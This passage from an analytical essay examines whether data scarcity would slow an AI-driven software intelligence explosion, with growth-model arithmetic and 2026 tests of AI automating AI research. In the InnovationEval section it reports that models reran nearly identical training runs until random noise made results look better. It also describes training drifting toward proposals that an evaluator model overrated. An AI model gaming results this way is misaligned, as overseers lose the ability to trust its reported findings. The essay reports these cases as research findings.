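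An AI could write a paper about the new method and add it to the next model's training data. Davidson doubts that this would be enough, because today's models did not learn about the Transformer from the original paper alone. AI would have to write many varied examples of the method in use, or become able to learn from less data. He calls this extra burden the paradigm tax. A company could avoid it by ignoring promising new methods, but that would slow progress too.

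Davidson expects these obstacles to slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating, and would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long.

### A multiplier or an exponent

Davidson's conclusion depends on the handicap being about the same size at every stage. If making data without human help is equally hard for each new generation of AI, relative to making it with human help, every step takes longer by the same factor. In the growth equation, this divides the constant k by a fixed number and leaves the exponents λ and b unchanged. A constant handicap therefore can't change whether progress accelerates, which depends only on the exponents.

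The table illustrates this with made-up numbers. Without a handicap, each step takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handicap | 10 weeks | 9 weeks | 8.1 weeks | 7.3 weeks |
| Every step takes 50 percent longer | 15 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 10.9 |
| 50 percent longer at first, with the handicap growing by 15 percent a step | 15 | 15.5 | 16.1 | 16.6 |

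A handicap that grows with S changes the exponent. If it grows as S^δ, the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ − b − δ), and progress accelerates only if δ is smaller than λ − b. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, λ − b is 0.05, so the acceleration would end if the handicap grew by more than about 3.5 percent with each doubling of software. Even if r were 3.6, with λ unchanged, growth of 16 percent per doubling would be enough to end it. A constant handicap would not end the acceleration, even if it were very large.

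Davidson argues from symmetry that the handicap is constant. Every generation above the human-quality ceiling lacks human material, and every new method starts without a corpus. This shows that the handicap exists at every stage, but not that it stays the same size. It would stay the same size only if the work of producing each new generation's data grew no faster than the supply of AI labour that does it.

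The handicap could shrink or grow. It would shrink if AI learned from less data, and Davidson expects the paradigm tax to disappear once AI can master a new method from a few documents. It would grow if better material took disproportionately more thinking to produce, or if errors became harder to catch. Simple filters already let through too many faulty tasks just beyond a model's ability, and human experts who could catch those faults would become less useful as AI moved further past them. To settle this, researchers would have to measure how much compute several successive models need to produce data that improves the next model by a fixed amount.

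Davidson also points out that data in many fields has already been approaching the human-quality ceiling. If software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, which he finds plausible, the effect of reaching the ceiling is probably small. But companies have greatly increased their spending on chips and experts over the same period, which could have hidden a slowdown. If the supply of chips were fixed, companies could not offset a slowdown in this way.

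### What past progress already includes

Forecasts of an explosion extrapolate from past software progress. Some of that progress, including perhaps more than half of the recent gains in pretraining, used up a finite stock of human data. If a share d of past doublings came from a source that is now running out, and nothing replaces it, r falls to r(1 − d). If r starts at 1.2, a d of 17 percent is enough to bring it below 1. If d were 50 percent, r would fall to 0.6, and Davidson and Houlden's 58 percent chance of acceleration would fall to 27 percent.

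That correction is probably too large for Davidson and Houlden's estimate, because of how they arrived at it. They began with a value of 1.4 from computer vision, where researchers usually compare methods on standard sets of images, so better data should explain little of it. Then they made several adjustments:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value, from computer vision | 1.4 |
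| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Gains from post-training | 4 |
| Experiment compute no longer grows | 3 |
| The largest available training runs no longer grow | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Human data most likely entered the estimate through post-training. Davidson and Houlden multiply r by about 1.45 to account for post-training gains, and without that adjustment the final figure would be 0.83. Some of these gains came from better prompts or tools, which need little outside data, and others came from fine-tuning on human demonstrations and preferences. Whether the median is above 1 therefore depends on gains that partly relied on human data. Davidson and Houlden adjust for experiment compute and the size of training runs, but not for an end to the supply of human data.

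The same reasoning applies to θ. If data grew as fast as the research workforce over the period economists used to measure r, a forecaster should multiply r by 1 − θ once data stops growing. If data was already fixed during that period, the measured r includes the effect of the shortage and needs no correction.

Ho's essay for Epoch AI identifies errors that push estimates of r in both directions. In some analyses, software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, but Ho's best guess is tenfold. He expects this correction to raise estimates of r several-fold. If research effort grew at the same rate as before, r would roughly double, since a tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings and a threefold gain is 1.6. But many past improvements helped mainly because companies were also scaling up training compute, which they couldn't do with a fixed supply of chips. Davidson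 accepts that this could halve r and prevent an explosion, but he classifies it as a shortage of compute, not of data.

Overall, Ho now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before he reviewed the evidence, but he suggests that data could make one more likely. The limit on training compute may apply less to progress that comes from better data, so AI could perhaps drive an explosion just by building better reinforcement-learning environments. In the illustration above, this would mean a φ close to 1 or higher, with AI producing the scarce input at least as fast as it improves software. Ho does not know how far this could go, and notes that improvements in data may also depend on scale. The environments that models have built without much human help so far are mostly short problems with exact answers, so his suggestion remains largely untested for longer problems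 and those without exact answers.

### How well AI does the research today

All these models begin with AI that can do AI research, and several groups tested in 2026 how close current systems are. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can discover a training method as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. The method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

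Neither model found a method comparable to the human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15 percent. The model also seemed to have copied existing techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made their results look better, and their write-ups barely mentioned existing work. People had to check every result, so human judgement was still an input to this research.

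Owen and Bye also tested newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of the published method but did not match the full method, and Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but abandoned it after several failed experiments. This fits Davidson's argument that one write-up is not enough for a model to master a new technique, though the models may have just been bad at running the experiments. InnovationEval has so far covered only one paper, so its result may be weak evidence about other kinds of research.

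Models do better when they can make many small improvements and measure each one. The company Prime Intellect tested this on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two AI agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline. But the agents relied on ideas that people had recently published, and staff intervened about 100 times. In a separate run where every idea had to pass a novelty check, the agents failed to improve on the baseline.

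Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) compared 18 models over 153 runs without internet access. The agents started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82 percent of the gap. Most models found similar ideas, all close to methods already in the literature. The best models differed in how they experimented. They repeated borderline tests, went back to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe, and removed components that no longer helped.

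These agents could clearly do a lot with the existing stock of human ideas, but the tests give little evidence that they can add to it. If that stock is part of Q, it could run short during an explosion. Prime Intellect was unsure whether the lack of new ideas came from a real limit or from the contest, which rewards fine-tuning an optimizer.

Results also vary with the kind of problem. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports an automated search in which models proposed ideas, the system ran the experiments, and the results guided further ideas. In post-training, the search raised accuracy from 48.0 to 69.4 percent, just above the best human expert's 68.8. In pretraining, it cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human expert cut it to 2.1 minutes.

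*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures at least the experimental part of the skill that Davidson says models have few examples to learn from. A model receives a research problem, designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs them. If the model reaches an expert's score with half the compute, Sherburn counts its taste as twice the expert's. The best model, Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 against the best human attempt at each of eight tasks (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models' taste on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although their final scores have improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 15 months.

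This is good evidence that a shortage of recorded examples has not kept models from learning to design experiments well. But TasteVal supplies the research problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose a promising one. InnovationEval left more of that choice to the models, and they did much worse.

### Learning research from experiments

AI could also learn to do research from its own experiments, which can be run on chips. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to propose changes to how other models are trained. Ordinary reinforcement learning would require a real training run to score each proposal. They estimate that 25,600 such runs for one of their larger target models would take over 1.1 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million.

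They had GPT-6 Sol predict the results instead, using records of 100 real experiments. At three points during training, they ran the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highest and added the outcomes to its records. The whole process used 200 real experiments to train on about 24,600 proposals, and the experiments and predictions together cost $40,100. Their real experiments cost roughly $200 each on average, so running every proposal would have cost about $5 million.

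On new tasks with standard language models, the trained model's proposals lowered error by an average of 0.017 bits per byte, compared with 0.007 for GPT-6 Sol's. Giving GPT-6 Sol access to 300 past experiments did not improve its average. The trained model also did better than GPT-6 Sol on a family of models that Lin and colleagues had left out of training. Skill in proposing experiments can therefore come from a few hundred results, without any recordings of human researchers.

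The real experiments were essential, though. When GPT-6 Sol kept only its original 100 records, its accuracy in picking the better of two proposals fell from 72 percent early in training to 37 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Training had shifted toward proposals whose value GPT-6 Sol overestimated, as also happens when training against a fixed reward model. In one case, GPT-6 Sol kept predicting gains from an optimizer change that made results worse, and the share of training proposals using the affected model family rose from 30 to 79 percent. In the version with new experiments, that share fell to 8 percent, and accuracy was still 61 percent at the end of an extended run with a fourth set of experiments.

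In this kind of research, compute can supply the missing data only by running experiments. Davidson and Houlden already include experiment compute as a fixed input, so a forecaster who added the results as a separate Q would count the same shortage twice. A separate term makes sense for inputs that experiments inside a data centre can't provide, such as human judgements about which results matter, or evidence of how well a new model works outside the data centre. Lin and colleagues' method also needs fewer real experiments for each proposal, so a fixed amount of experiment compute can evaluate more proposals. Their predictions came from a leading model trained on a great deal of human writing about current methods, so the reduction might be smaller for a method that nobody had written about.
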